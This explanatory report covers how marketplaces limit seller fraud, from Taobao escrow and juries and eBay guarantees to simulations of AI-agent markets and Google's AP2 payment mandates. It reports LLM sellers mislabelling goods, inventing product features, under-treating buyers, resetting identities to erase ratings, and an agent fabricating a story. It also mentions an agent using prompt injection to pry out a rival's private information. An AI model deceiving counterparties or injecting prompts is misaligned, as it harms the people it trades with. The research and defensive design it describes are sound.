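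Buyers of some goods cannot tell whether they have been deceived, however long they have to confirm receipt. Liu visited a popular Taobao shop that sold hairy crabs from Yangcheng Lake, which fetch a much higher price than other crabs, and calculated from the owner's figures that the shop sold far more than it could raise. A local expert suspected that it was also selling crabs from elsewhere that had been dipped briefly in the lake. A buyer who enjoys such a crab will confirm receipt because nothing seems wrong with it.

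The labelled wheat photographs in the earlier example are more like seeds than jackets, because the buyer may discover that the labels are wrong only after training a classifier on them. By then, the seller may already have received the money under a ten-day default.

### Letting other users decide

When a Taobao seller refuses a refund, the buyer can ask either Taobao's staff or a jury of other users to decide. Alibaba set up the juries in 2012. A former employee who helped design them told Liu that the company did this mainly because the disputes were complex and hard to resolve alone, not because there were so many.

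Jurors are unpaid volunteers. They must have had an account for more than a year, have a good credit history on the platform, and pass an exam on the type of case they want to judge (Kwan, Yang and Zhang, 2024, *Crowd-Judging on Two-Sided Platforms*). The system assigns cases in random batches, which makes it hard for a seller to get friends onto a panel. Jurors look at photographs, delivery receipts and chat records without learning who the parties are, and they vote without talking to one another. They earn the same points whether or not they vote with the majority.

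For much of the period Kwan and colleagues studied, the first side to get 16 votes won, so a panel could have up to 31 members. Taobao lowered the threshold to seven votes in August 2017 and returned it to 16 in January 2018. If the buyer wins, Taobao can refund them from the payment it has frozen or from a deposit the seller keeps with the platform.

By the end of 2018, 1.7 million jurors had cast more than 100 million votes in 16 million cases, some of them about matters such as abusive reviews. Kwan and colleagues analysed the 618,329 disputes over purchases that juries decided between June 2016 and February 2018. When seven votes were enough, the median case took 73 minutes. When 16 were needed, it took 22 hours, still faster than the three or four days that Taobao's staff usually needed.

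Sellers complained that the juries were biased, since about 80% of jurors were buyers. To test this, Kwan and colleagues compared how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. Sellers were about 4 percentage points more likely to side with the seller. The gap reached 23 points among jurors with no experience but was 95% smaller among those with the median level of experience. In a simulation, the bias changed the result in at most 2% of cases. Larger panels did little to reduce the bias, because the extra seats went to less experienced jurors. Sending close cases to experienced jurors worked better.

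This is reassuring about bias, but it does not show how often the juries were right, because nobody had a correct answer to compare their verdicts with. If a doctored photograph fooled buyers and sellers equally, the measured bias would be zero. The most active 1% of jurors cast more than 70% of the votes, and the median vote came from someone who had judged more than 10,000 cases. Taobao was in effect relying on a small group of experienced, unpaid jurors more than on a large crowd.

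### Who pays for the refund

eBay relied heavily on reputation. Buyers rated sellers, and sellers with good records could earn a badge. eBay later added a guarantee. As Maryam Saeedi, an economist who studied the change, explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *What Is the Best Way To Protect Consumers Online?*, a buyer whose item is not as described gets the price and the shipping back, and the seller also has to pay for the return.

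Hui, Saeedi, Shen and Sundaresan (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, found that after eBay introduced the guarantee, the extra price that the badge earned fell, more low-quality sellers left, and the quality of sellers rose. They estimate that the guarantee increased total welfare, the combined gains of everyone in the market, by 2.9%. Saeedi adds that the sellers who stayed improved because exaggerating had become expensive, and that the number of claims did not rise much.

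A made-up example shows why sellers with badges lost some of their advantage. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a buyer if it is as described and nothing otherwise. Sellers with a badge send a bad item 2% of the time, and other sellers 8%. The badge is then worth up to $6 to the buyer. If a guarantee covers four fifths of any loss, the badge is worth only $1.20. The guarantee would make it easier for an honest newcomer to compete, but a seller who had spent years earning the badge could reasonably resent it.

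Eachnet had tried a guarantee years earlier, with worse results. From October 2001 it reimbursed cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, which covered the full price of 98% of sales. In September 2002, probably because claims had become too expensive, it lowered the limit to 1,000 yuan and made buyers bear the first 100 yuan of any loss. A buyer who lost 500 yuan could then recover 400, and one who lost 100 could recover nothing. The change let Cai and colleagues compare sales that lost different amounts of coverage. Where protection was more generous, sellers received less positive feedback and more official warnings for cheating, there were fewer sellers and listings, and fewer listings ended in a sale.

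Cai and colleagues explain this with a model in which some sellers are always honest and others cheat whenever supplying the goods honestly would cost them more than the penalty they expect. Protection makes buyers willing to pay more, and the higher prices especially attract sellers who are willing to cheat. Eachnet paid the refunds itself. Sellers caught cheating were warned but not fined, and they had to leave only after three warnings.

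On eBay the dishonest seller bore much of the cost, which probably explains a good part of the difference. Eachnet also had no secure payment system and operated in a younger market with weaker courts, which may explain some of it too.

Making sellers pay lets buyers cheat by hiding that they caused a fault or by inventing one. eBay's *Seller protections* offers its top-rated Canadian sellers up to $8 towards the return label when a buyer falsely claims that an item was not as described. The sum is small, but a platform with many sales can pay it without a long investigation.

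A seller of an expensive item can have an outside expert vouch for it. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) compares eBay listings graded by the seller with listings graded by an independent company. A good reputation raised the price of self-graded items, but independent grading weakened that advantage. Sellers with weak reputations and valuable items tended to favour independent grading. In September 2020, eBay began having independent experts inspect every watch sold for $2,000 or more in the United States. An agent with no trading history could also use independent inspection to vouch for its goods, if it sold something an expert could inspect at a reasonable price.

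### When the holder takes the money

A hold also puts a large amount of other people's money in someone's hands. In the simplest fraud, a thief offers a car for sale, insists on escrow for safety and recommends an escrow website that the thief secretly runs. The buyer pays and never hears from the site again. Taobao's buyers were less exposed to this fraud because the hold was part of the marketplace's own checkout.

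Evolution was a darknet market with a working escrow service, and its owners robbed it. People could reach the site only through the anonymity network Tor, and it sold mainly drugs and other illegal goods. Digital Citizens Alliance's *Illegal Drug Market Operators' Scam Sends Shockwaves Across DarkNet* (2015) counted 34,000 listings there shortly before it closed. Traders had joined partly because they expected the escrow to reduce fraud, but it also gave the administrators direct access to the money, as KrebsOnSecurity (2015) pointed out.

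In March 2015 the owners pretended that technical problems were delaying withdrawals, then shut the site and disappeared with the bitcoin. Some merchants put the loss at $12 million, and Digital Citizens Alliance estimated it at up to $15 million. The Washington Post cautioned that no outsider could be sure how much the owners had held.

The longer a market holds payments, the more its owners can gain by stealing them. Suppose a market charges a 4% fee and keeps each payment for ten days. At any moment it holds ten days of sales, which equals 250 days of fees. With a 30-day hold, the owners could steal more than two years of fees at once. So the longer deadline that would have protected the buyers of rose seeds also makes theft more attractive. Alipay had the same incentive, but it belonged to a company that the police could find and that had a far larger business to lose.

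An intermediary that settles disputes also collects sensitive information about buyers and sellers, which its staff can misuse. When another darknet market, Wall Street Market, collapsed in 2019, one of its moderators demanded 0.05 bitcoin, about $280, from individual buyers and sellers. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), he threatened to give the police details that they had sent unencrypted in support requests.

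Security Intelligence's *Vanishing Species* pointed to signatures from several parties as a way to limit such thefts. In the usual version, the buyer pays into a bitcoin address with three keys, any two of which can move the money. The buyer, the seller and the market each hold one key, so the owners of Evolution could not have emptied such addresses alone. If the sale goes well, the buyer and seller sign together. If they disagree, the market decides and signs with the winner.

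Two key holders can still collude. A market that secretly sides with a seller can give the seller every payment, and a market owner who also trades there under another name already holds two of the keys in those trades. If the market vanishes during a dispute, neither the buyer nor the seller can move the money alone, so the more stubborn one can demand a share of it in return for signing.

### Which of this an open network of agents has

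A hold with a deadline needs only a clock and a program that can move money, so agents can use one without a marketplace, for example in a smart contract. They can also use two-of-three keys. Agents may be able to use shorter holds than people do, since an agent can check a file within seconds of receiving it. But a deadline that pays the seller by default is risky for a buying agent that crashes or misses a message, because the seller is paid if the buyer doesn't object in time.

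The rest of what made Taobao and eBay work is harder to copy. Both companies could see complaints, refunds and messages from millions of sales, and notice when a seller had an unusual number of angry customers. A public blockchain shows that a payment took place, but not whether the buyer was happy with the goods. Even with its data, Taobao struggles to catch fake reviews, and an employee admitted to Liu that the fakers keep getting better at imitating real customers.

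Taobao can also suspend a seller. Banned sellers sometimes open a new shop with another person's national ID, but they have to find such a person first. An agent on an open network needs only new keys to start again, and nobody has the power to keep it out. Deposits like those Taobao's sellers keep with the platform would work better for agents, because a cheat loses the deposit even if it returns under a new name.

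Somebody would also have to pay for small losses that nobody can prove were a seller's fault. eBay can cover an $8 label from its fees, but a protocol that charges no fees has no such fund. Eachnet's retreat in 2002 suggests that even a dominant marketplace can find refunds too expensive.

User juries may be the hardest part to adapt to transactions between AI agents. Taobao's random selection worked because Alibaba controlled the accounts and could exclude people with poor records. On an open network, the seller of the wheat photographs could create 100,000 juror accounts overnight and wait for some to be selected. Requiring accounts to be a year old would only delay the fraud, because the seller could create them a year in advance.

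## Experiments with AI traders: ratings, staked warranties and liability rules

The traders on Taobao and eBay were people, but researchers have begun to test similar protections in markets where the buyers and sellers are AI agents. Three simulations let the sellers cheat and vary the rules that might stop them. Two experiments at the AI company Anthropic involved real belongings but gave nobody much reason to cheat.

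### A shop where sellers can lie about quality

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop where ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. A high-quality item costs the seller $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The shop fixes the prices, so sellers cannot undercut one another, but they can label a low-quality item as high quality. Buyers learn an item's true quality only after paying.

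In one version of the shop, buyers can only give sellers a thumbs up or down. In the other, a seller can also attach a staked warranty, which means backing its claim with a bond that it forfeits if the claim is false. The bond is $8 for a claim of high quality and $2 for a claim of low quality. A buyer who received something worse than advertised can pay $1 to challenge the seller, and collects the bond if the challenge succeeds. The payoffs from one sale are:

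seller's profit = P − C − δE

buyer's gain = V − P + δ(E − 1)

P is the price for the advertised quality, C is the cost of the item the seller actually supplied, V is that item's value to the buyer, and E is the bond. δ is 1 if the buyer challenges successfully and 0 otherwise.

| Claim of high quality | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 8 − 4 = +$4 | 12 − 8 = +$4 |
| False, no successful challenge | 8 − 2 = +$6 | 4 − 8 = −$4 |
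| False, successful challenge | 8 − 2 − 8 = −$2 | 4 − 8 + 8 − 1 = +$3 |

If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, lying under warranty earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars. This is less than the $4 earned by honest selling once p exceeds one quarter. A payment hold with a full refund would give the same threshold, because the bond equals the price. A $16 bond would lower the threshold to one eighth. A hold delays the seller's revenue, while a bond requires the seller to put up $8 of its own money.

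Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. The averages per run were:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and staked warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Honest high-quality items | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low-quality items sold as high quality | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Deception fell from 12.8% of sales to 3.0%, and both sides earned more. The number of honest high-quality items swung widely from round to round with ratings alone, but with warranties it stayed between 32 and 38 and did not drop as the end approached. In an earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers, which Lei and colleagues cite, warranties also reduced cheating.

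The comparison puts ratings at a greater disadvantage than it appears to, because a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. The buyers together had $600 to spend each round, more than twice what the sellers could supply, and they bought every item on offer. A seller with the standard budget of $18 could make nine cheap items, label them all high quality and earn $54 a round, while four honestly labeled high-quality items would earn $16. A seller seeking only profit would have lied every time. GPT-4o lied far less often, but this reflects the model's own tendencies more than the effect of ratings.

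Lei and colleagues suggest that sales rose because buyers took the warranty as a sign of credibility. But buyers bought everything on offer in both versions, so the increase must have come from what sellers chose to make.

The totals also suggest that no seller ever lost a bond. Fourteen lies at $6 each come to $84, exactly the profit Lei and colleagues report from dishonest sales in the warranty market. The buyers' total also matches a market with no successful challenges. Either the sellers lied only about items without a warranty, or the deceived buyers did not challenge. The warranty seems to have worked as a deterrent, and the buyers of those 14 items recovered nothing.

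This makes the result fragile. Since buyers also bought items without a warranty, a shrewd seller would have attached warranties to its true claims and left them off its false ones. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, mostly did not exploit this loophole, but a newer model might. Buyers could close it by refusing any claim of high quality that lacks a warranty. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers did this and challenged every false claim, honesty would be the sellers' best strategy.

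Posting the bond also seems not to have tied up the sellers' money. A high-quality item costs $4 to make and its bond requires another $8, so an $18 budget covers only one such item. Yet sellers in the warranty market averaged 3.6 honest high-quality items per round. Either few of those items carried a warranty or the bond did not count against the budget. A small firm that had to lock up real money would offer fewer warranties.

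Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in the ratings-only market. When asked to imagine that the current round was the last, every seller chose to sell low-quality goods. In 63% of answers, sellers said they would also reset their identity to erase bad ratings, and they did so about 11 times per run. The questions were rather leading, since the researchers, when asking about identity, told sellers that they had already committed fraud and offered them a clean record. The sellers' instructions also made profit their only objective.

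The tally published with these interviews lists 131.6 misdescribed items per run, nearly three times the 45.8 in the main comparison. Lei and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the amount of deception is less certain than the fact that it dropped.

### Pressure, and mistakes by the evaluator

Lei and colleagues tested whether the protections held up under stress by opening a channel where sellers could talk and posting bad news in it. One message announced higher platform fees, another a price war, and a third a loan payment the seller could not afford.

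| Message to sellers | Lies per run, ratings only | Lies per run, with warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warranties did little to counter the price-war message, although buyers still gained more with warranties than without. The ratings-only results are puzzling, because sellers under pressure lied much less than sellers under no pressure, who lied 45.8 times. Only the pressured sellers had a channel for talking to one another, which may have made them more honest, but the design cannot separate the effect of the channel from that of the bad news. The messages also did not change what anyone earned, since a seller who read about a price war still sold at the shop's fixed prices. The experiment therefore tested how GPT-4o reacts to alarming text more than how a business behaves when its margins shrink.

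The most generous assumption was that buyers saw the true quality of every purchase without effort and the evaluator never misjudged a challenge. If the evaluator instead wrongly sides with a dishonest buyer with probability f, a buyer with a good item gains 8f − 1 dollars on average by complaining, which is profitable when f is above one eighth. At an error rate of one in five, a false complaint earns the buyer 60 cents, and if every buyer complains, the honest seller's profit falls from $4 to $2.40. Doubling the bond to $16 would make false complaints profitable at any error rate above one in sixteen. A large bond therefore needs an accurate evaluator. An error rate of one in sixteen would be hard to achieve for the labelled wheat photographs, where even experts may disagree about a brown leaf.

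### When the platform sees only complaints

A marketplace often has no way to check a seller's claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this case with GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, all of which were already dated when the paper appeared in July 2026. The AI sellers wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues, but knew only some of each product's true features. They could leave out the rest or invent claims such as "fully waterproof".

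Under competitive pressure, the sellers invented features in 63% to 80% of listings even when told to be honest. When Yang and colleagues showed AI buyers an honest listing and one with invented features for the same product, three of the four models nearly always chose the dishonest listing. Gemma chose it 80% of the time when it had a single invented feature.

Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty that uses only complaints, some of which come from satisfied customers by mistake. After each round, a seller's rating falls by

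c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the share of customers who complain, and τ is the share that the platform forgives, about 7.5% in the simulation, so an honest seller with a few mistaken complaints loses nothing. The seller's current rating is r, from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. With λ at about 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating is penalized 4.6 times as heavily for each excess complaint as one with a rating of zero. Yang and colleagues assume that customers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully and so complain less often when misled. The steeper penalty makes up for this.

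Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty. Dishonest sellers lost customers, which protected buyers, but the penalty alone hardly changed how often they lied. They became more honest only when the software also inserted a note after their rating fell, advising them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider what they had been doing. If the note stayed in the seller's memory, the share of invented claims settled at about 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma.

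On an open network, the principal writes the seller's instructions and a marketplace could not require such a note, though a principal who wanted to keep its customers might add one.

The method also fails if misled customers complain barely more often than satisfied ones. Complaints from Taobao's rose-seed buyers would have provided very little information, because the buyers could not recognise a counterfeit for months.

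### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

For some purchases, the buyer may never learn whether the seller was honest, because only the seller knows what the buyer needed. Economists call these credence goods, and car repair is the usual example. An agent that hires another agent to fix a faulty dataset of ten thousand labeled photographs is in a similar position. If the seller relabels them all, the buyer cannot tell whether correcting fifty would have been enough.

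In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated such a market with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and does not know which. A full treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. The buyer gains 10 if the seller solves the problem and nothing otherwise, but pays either way. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

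Each seller posts a price for each treatment. Buyers pick a seller or stay out, and whoever picks a seller must accept its diagnosis. The seller can then cheat in three ways:

- Under-treatment means giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem, which leaves the problem unsolved.
- Over-treatment means giving the full treatment to a buyer who needed only the cheap one.
- Overcharging means giving the cheap treatment and billing for the full one.

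Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules. With no rules, all three frauds are possible. With verifiable treatment, the buyer can see which treatment it received, so the seller must bill for that treatment and cannot overcharge. Under liability, the seller must solve the buyer's problem, so it cannot under-treat.

In theory, verifiable treatment should work as well as liability. Competing sellers would charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one, earning 1 on either, so they would have no reason to recommend the wrong one. Buyers would avoid any seller who earned more on one treatment than the other. The eight traders would together gain 24 per round, compared with 12 under no rules, where every seller would give everyone the cheap treatment.

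Erlei and Meub also varied the agents' objective. Some had none beyond playing the game, and others had a line telling them to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. They ran 50 one-shot markets for each combination of rule and objective, 600 in all. The share of buyers who entered the market was:

| Rule | No stated objective | Own payoff | Fairness | Combined payoff |
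|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | None | None | Almost all |
| Verifiable treatment | All | None | None | All |
| Liability | All | All | All | All |

The average prices, rounded here, explain much of this. With no rules and no stated objective, sellers asked 5 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the full one, and always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge 8. Buyers were wise to stay out, because the cheap treatment works half the time and they would have lost 3 on average (0.5 × 10 − 8 = −3).

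With verifiable treatment, the same model set prices of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the full one. Its margins were 2 and 1 respectively, and it planned to give every buyer the cheap treatment. A buyer could then expect 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out, yet every buyer entered. The buyers apparently responded to the lower prices without working out which treatment the margins gave the seller a reason to provide.

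Under liability, buyers did not need this reasoning. Sellers with no stated objective charged 8 for either treatment, so a buyer who was certain of a cure could expect 10 − 8 = 2, and only had to see that 2 is more than 1.6. The sellers still overcharged for cheap treatments and kept most of the gains, but they solved the buyers' problems.

The liability in this simulation is much stronger than anything a court provides. The program stopped sellers from leaving a big problem untreated, so no buyer had to prove a breach, find the seller or collect from one that had no money. This is closer to having an evaluator that never errs and a seller that can always pay. Erlei and Meub also tested liability only in one-shot markets.

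### Repeated dealings, and how people did

For the other two sets of rules, Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets per combination, and the same agents met for 16 rounds in each market. In half of the combinations, buyers could recognise sellers and remember how each had treated them. These memories were private, unlike eBay's public ratings, so a seller could cheat one buyer without the others finding out.

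Trade recovered because sellers cut their prices. When agents were told to maximise their own payoff and there were no rules, almost all buyers took part from the fourth round onward, but the fraud continued. The table shows the share of treated big problems that received only the cheap treatment, alongside results from a 2011 experiment with people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, whose design Erlei and Meub followed.

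| Sellers | No rules | No rules, buyers recognise sellers | Verifiable | Verifiable, buyers recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Human sellers cheated less when buyers could see the treatment, and even less when buyers could recognise them. The AI sellers' conduct depended almost entirely on the sentence that stated their objective. Buyers did not punish cheating by switching to other sellers, so letting them see the treatment or recognise the seller gave a selfish seller little reason to change.

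Prices were also lower among AI traders than among people, and purchases were concentrated among fewer sellers. An active human seller served about 1.6 buyers per round, while an AI seller usually served around three of the four. If AI buyers all choose the cheapest offer, one dishonest seller can reach most of the market.

Erlei and Meub also report that verifiable treatment often reduced the traders' combined income and that recognising sellers sometimes raised it. These results are less reliable than the fraud rates. In the condition where sellers under-treated 87% of big problems, the group should have earned less than 14 per round on average, but the published figure is 20.2. The prices and payoffs imply that only about 27% of purchases in that condition involved a big problem, compared with about 60% for the same model when treatment was verifiable and sellers were unrecognisable. Both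 shares should have been close to half. A cheap treatment solves every small problem, so much of the difference in income reflects which problems the buyers happened to have.

The sellers with kinder objectives were honest, but those who maximised the combined payoff lost money in markets without verifiable treatment because they priced too low. A principal could not run a business that way for long. It might also falsely claim that its agent had a fair objective, so the buyer would need someone to inspect the agent's instructions. Such openness may benefit sellers too. In an earlier study by Erlei, well-meaning human sellers won customers from selfish ones by delegating their decisions to an AI model whose objective the buyers could see.

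### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) had AI agents trade real belongings. In December 2025, Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to trade with in a Slack channel, where it posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employee.

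Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel and told the employees only afterwards which one counted. In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard, a broken folding bike and 19 ping-pong balls. All the agents in that market and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the remaining two markets, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model.

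People with the weaker model, Haiku, completed about two fewer deals on average than people with Opus. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the estimated price differences could be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals.

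People in the real market bought an average of about 2.7 items and sold about the same number. At that rate, having the weaker agent would cost a person roughly $14, not counting the deals it failed to make.

The employees hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. But it makes sense that a seller who doesn't know about the $65 is content with $38 for a broken bike.

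None of the third parties discussed so far would catch this kind of loss. The counterparty is genuine, the bike arrives as described, the price is within the agent's limits and the payment arrives on time, so escrow would correctly release the $38. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies that others have proposed: a basic agent service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. An independent price estimate before the agent commits would be simpler, but there are too few sales of broken folding bikes to produce a reliable one.

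The shared employer made an intermediary mostly unnecessary. Everyone in the Slack channel was a known colleague, so a seller who lied about a snowboard would have seen the buyer again at work. Anthropic added each person's sales to the $100, subtracted their purchases and paid the balance as a gift card, so no buyer could fail to pay. People handed over the goods in person, so buyers could look at them. The experiment therefore shows that agents can find and agree deals in ordinary language, but it provides little evidence about whether strangers' agents would keep them.

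Two incidents show what might go wrong without those supports. One agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned. Another, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its principal's dog, invented a story about having just moved house. This was funny between colleagues, but a stranger could have relied on a similar invention about the condition of a bicycle.

### A sequel with books

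In Anthropic's *Project Swap*, a follow-up published in September 2026, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for another. After a five-minute chat, the agent ranked ten books by how much it thought its principal would like them. For any two of those books, the agent and its principal agreed on which was better 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, rather than because they traded badly. Escrow cannot fix that, since a person can receive exactly the book their agent agreed to and still not want it.

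Anthropic repeated the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. As in the earlier Project Deal, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Tough instructions had made no measurable difference in Project Deal but gave agents a slight advantage with the books, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Financial Times reporting. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their principals wanted less so that everyone would get one. A principal might admire this or might feel that the agent had no right to make that concession.

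The same article describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents. In one, an agent used prompt injection to try to make its opponent reveal private information. An agent that reveals its principal's highest acceptable price can lose money on a trade that would pass every later check.

### Where the results clash

The honesty of AI sellers varied widely across the experiments. GPT-4o misdescribed about one sale in eight, the models in the catalogue experiment padded most of their listings, and GPT-5.1 under-treated nearly every buyer with a big problem unless told to care about someone else. The experiments differed in the temptations they gave sellers as well as in the models they used. Lei and colleagues let sellers lie outright about quality. Erlei and Meub called the seller "Player A" and avoided moral language, so cheating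 may have looked like an ordinary move in a game. An underwriter could not safely base a premium on any of these figures.

Instructions also had inconsistent effects. One sentence about fairness almost eliminated under-treatment by GPT-5.1, but Yang and colleagues tried six ways of asking for honesty and none worked reliably across models. One likely reason is that the fairness sentence gave the seller a new goal, whereas the honesty instructions only restricted how it pursued its existing goal of winning customers. The buyer has no control over either kind of instruction, because the seller's principal chooses the wording.

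The conflicting results on verification matter most for the design of escrow. Checking purchases seemed to deter sellers run by GPT-4o but had almost no effect on those run by GPT-5.1. In the shop, the buyer learned whether the item matched the seller's promise, while verification in the credence market showed which treatment the seller had supplied but not whether it was the right one. A release condition can likewise confirm what work was done without testing whether it was the work needed. If escrow pays once the seller proves that it corrected fifty labels, a seller can correct fifty labels in a dataset that needed five thousand corrections and still be paid. A condition based on the result, such as the classifier's accuracy on test photographs that the seller has never seen, would come closer to the liability rule.

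Such a condition shifts risk onto the seller, because the buyer's classifier may perform poorly even if the labels are perfect. An honest seller would want a higher price or a clear limit on its promise, and the agents would have to negotiate that limit. The experiments at Anthropic suggest that the agent with the stronger model would get better terms. Neither Lei and colleagues nor Erlei and Meub gave buyers and sellers models of different strength, so their results do not show how well a bond or a liability rule protects a buyer with a weak model from a seller with a much stronger one.

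## Signed permissions and agent credentials: Google's Agent Payments Protocol and the card networks

In the experiments with AI traders, agents did not have to prove they were allowed to trade, because the researchers had set them up to do so. But when an agent orders shoes from a shop on the open internet, the shop needs to know whether a real customer sent it, and the customer's bank needs to know whether the customer agreed to the price. Google and the card networks are trying to answer both questions with digital signatures.

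A digital signature relies on a pair of long numbers called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign a document. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the document since. If someone altered $199 to $1,990, the check would fail. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about someone. A bank might sign one stating that a certain public key belongs to the holder of a card ending in 4444, and a shop that trusts the bank could accept that key's signatures as the cardholder's. The check shows which key was used, but not whether the cardholder read the document or still had the phone that stores the private key.

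### One purchase through AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, sets rules for recording what a shopper has allowed an agent to buy. These records are called mandates, and the documentation for the current version, 0.2, illustrates them with a pair of gold sneakers.

Suppose the shopper will pay up to $200 for the sneakers but will be away when the agent buys them. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate, which describes what it may buy and where, and a Payment Mandate, which limits how much it may spend. Both are "open" because no order exists yet. Each expires after an hour and includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use the mandate.

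The shopper reads both mandates on a "trusted surface", such as a confirmation screen in a phone's wallet. This surface has to be ordinary software without a language model, because a model might misdescribe what the shopper is about to sign. The shopper confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs with the shopper's key.

The agent then visits the shop alone, fills a cart and receives a signed offer of the sneakers for $199. It writes a "closed" version of each mandate, which applies only to this offer, and signs both with its own key. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the offer, a short value computed from the offer's contents that would no longer match if anyone altered them.

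The credential provider, which supplies the shopper's payment details, checks the payment mandates and releases a token that substitutes for the card number. The shop checks that the shopper allowed the order, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that order. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all these checks to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses an AI model for the rest of the job.

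If the shopper is present, the open mandates are unnecessary, because the shopper can see the final offer and sign the closed mandates directly.

| Document | Content in the sneaker example | Signer, shopper absent | Signer, shopper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | One pair, women's size 9, from one named shop | Shopper | None needed |
| Open Payment Mandate | Up to $200, to that shop, for that order | Shopper | None needed |
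| Offer | $199, standard shipping, 30-day returns | Shop | Shop |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Copy and hash of the offer | Agent | Shopper |
| Closed Payment Mandate | $199, the shop, the card and the same hash | Agent | Shopper |
| Receipts | Whether the order and the payment succeeded | Shop and its processor | Shop and its processor |

A shop that is unsure what an absent shopper wanted can refuse the agent's signature and ask the shopper to come back and confirm.

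### When the agent is the attacker

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat the agent itself as a possible attacker. The mandate limits the damage from a bad choice but does not improve the choice. A shop's product page might persuade the agent to choose bad sneakers, but the credential provider should still refuse to pay more than the mandate's $200 limit or to pay a different shop.

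A mandate can also allow repeated purchases. A limit of $200 a month for a year allows up to $2,400 in spending, unless the mandate sets an overall budget of, say, $1,000. A shop that sees only its own sales cannot enforce such a budget, so the credential provider or card network has to track the total spent.

An agent might also use one open mandate twice before the first purchase goes through, so a shopper who set a $200 limit could be charged $400. AP2 forbids this and suggests guarding the agent's key with ordinary code that checks each purchase before signing. But credential providers and networks don't have to reject the second purchase, so the shopper's protection depends partly on software run by the agent's provider.

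Shops also need a reason to trust the shopper's signature. Either an outside issuer such as a bank vouches for the shopper's key, or the company that provides the agent signs on the shopper's behalf and each shop decides which of these companies to trust. The second arrangement is simpler, but a dishonest company could sign a mandate that the shopper never saw, and it would still pass the shop's checks. AP2 also allows one company to play every role in a purchase. The signatures would then show only that the company's records agree with one another, because no independent party would have witnessed the purchase.

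### Who governs the standard

Older descriptions of AP2 are out of date. FARIGATE, a vendor of mandate-checking software, points out that version 0.1 had Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates, while version 0.2 has the open and closed mandates described above.

Google no longer controls the protocol alone. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google announced that it was handing AP2 to the industry association best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its group on agent payments, while members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a related group on how people delegate tasks to agents. The alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 as a foundation that the payments group will evaluate and develop further, so the final standard may differ from AP2.

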